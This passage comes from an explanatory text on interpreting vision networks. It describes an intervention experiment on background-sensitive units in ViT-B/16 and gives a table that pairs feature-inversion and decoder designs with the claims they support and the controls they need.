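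In the later paper, Shu explicitly uses inversion only to suggest hypotheses and tests every causal claim by intervening in the network. Earlier inversions had suggested that the channels that raise a class score and the channels that lower it both contain the picture's background, while their combined output concentrates on the object. A network might therefore keep the background but respond to it only weakly, because the two groups' contributions cancel.

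For example, suppose the background's brightness b adds 3b to a score through one channel and subtracts 3b through another. A decoder can read b from either channel, but b has no effect on the score because the two contributions cancel. Weakening the second channel's response by 10% changes the score by 3b − 2.7b = 0.3b, which increases the background's effect on the score even though the weakened channel carries the background.

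Shu tested this prediction on ViT-B/16 by editing the backgrounds of bird photographs. Shu used one set of pictures to choose two groups of 384 units, then weakened each group's response to the edit by 10% on 264 new pictures. The table shows how much this changed the average size of the edit's effect on two class margins, in hundred-thousandths of a logit.

| Weakened group | First margin | Second margin |
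|---|---|---|
| First | +19.25 | −10.90 |
| Second | −7.64 | +40.50 |

The changes are tiny, partly because the intervention was so mild, but they have opposite signs. The same units counteract the background's influence on one comparison between classes and strengthen it on another. A claim that a network uses the background is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the decision, just as a claim about usable information must specify the decoder.

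### Designs and their controls

The table matches each design with the conclusion it supports, a common conclusion that goes too far, and the control that would test it.

| Design | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support | Control it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search without an image prior | An image with nearly this code exists and looks like this | A noisy result means the code has lost the photograph | A trained decoder on the same codes |
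| Search with an image prior | The visible content is compatible with the code | The code alone determines that content | Several starting points; weaker and stronger priors |
| Squared-error decoder | The code predicts this feature in pictures like the training set | Blurred detail is absent from the code | A larger decoder; a controlled change to the input |
| Generative decoder | Features that follow changes in the code are in the code | Every sharp detail is in the code | Codes from other pictures of the same class; re-encoding; unfamiliar pictures |
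| Metamers that people try to name | The network ignores differences that people notice | The code says nothing about the object in ordinary photographs | A check that the codes match; a decoder on the same layer |
| Clean and adversarial inversions | The original picture is still recoverable at this layer | The perturbation has not affected this layer | Direct comparison of codes, since reconstructions rarely resolve the perturbation; random noise of equal size |
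| DeconvNet or source-grounded inversion | A feature responds to this part of this input | The code contains the picture | The same code with another picture's switches or derivatives |
| Network with an exact inverse | Good classification does not require losing detail layer by layer | Ordinary classifiers keep the same detail | Inversion of the ordinary classifier itself |
| Inversion of a trained network by any method | The layer still contains this information, if the controls above succeed | Training taught the network to keep it | The same inversion on an untrained copy |
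| Any reconstruction from a code | The information is present | The network uses it for its decision | A change to the activations, with matched random changes for comparison |
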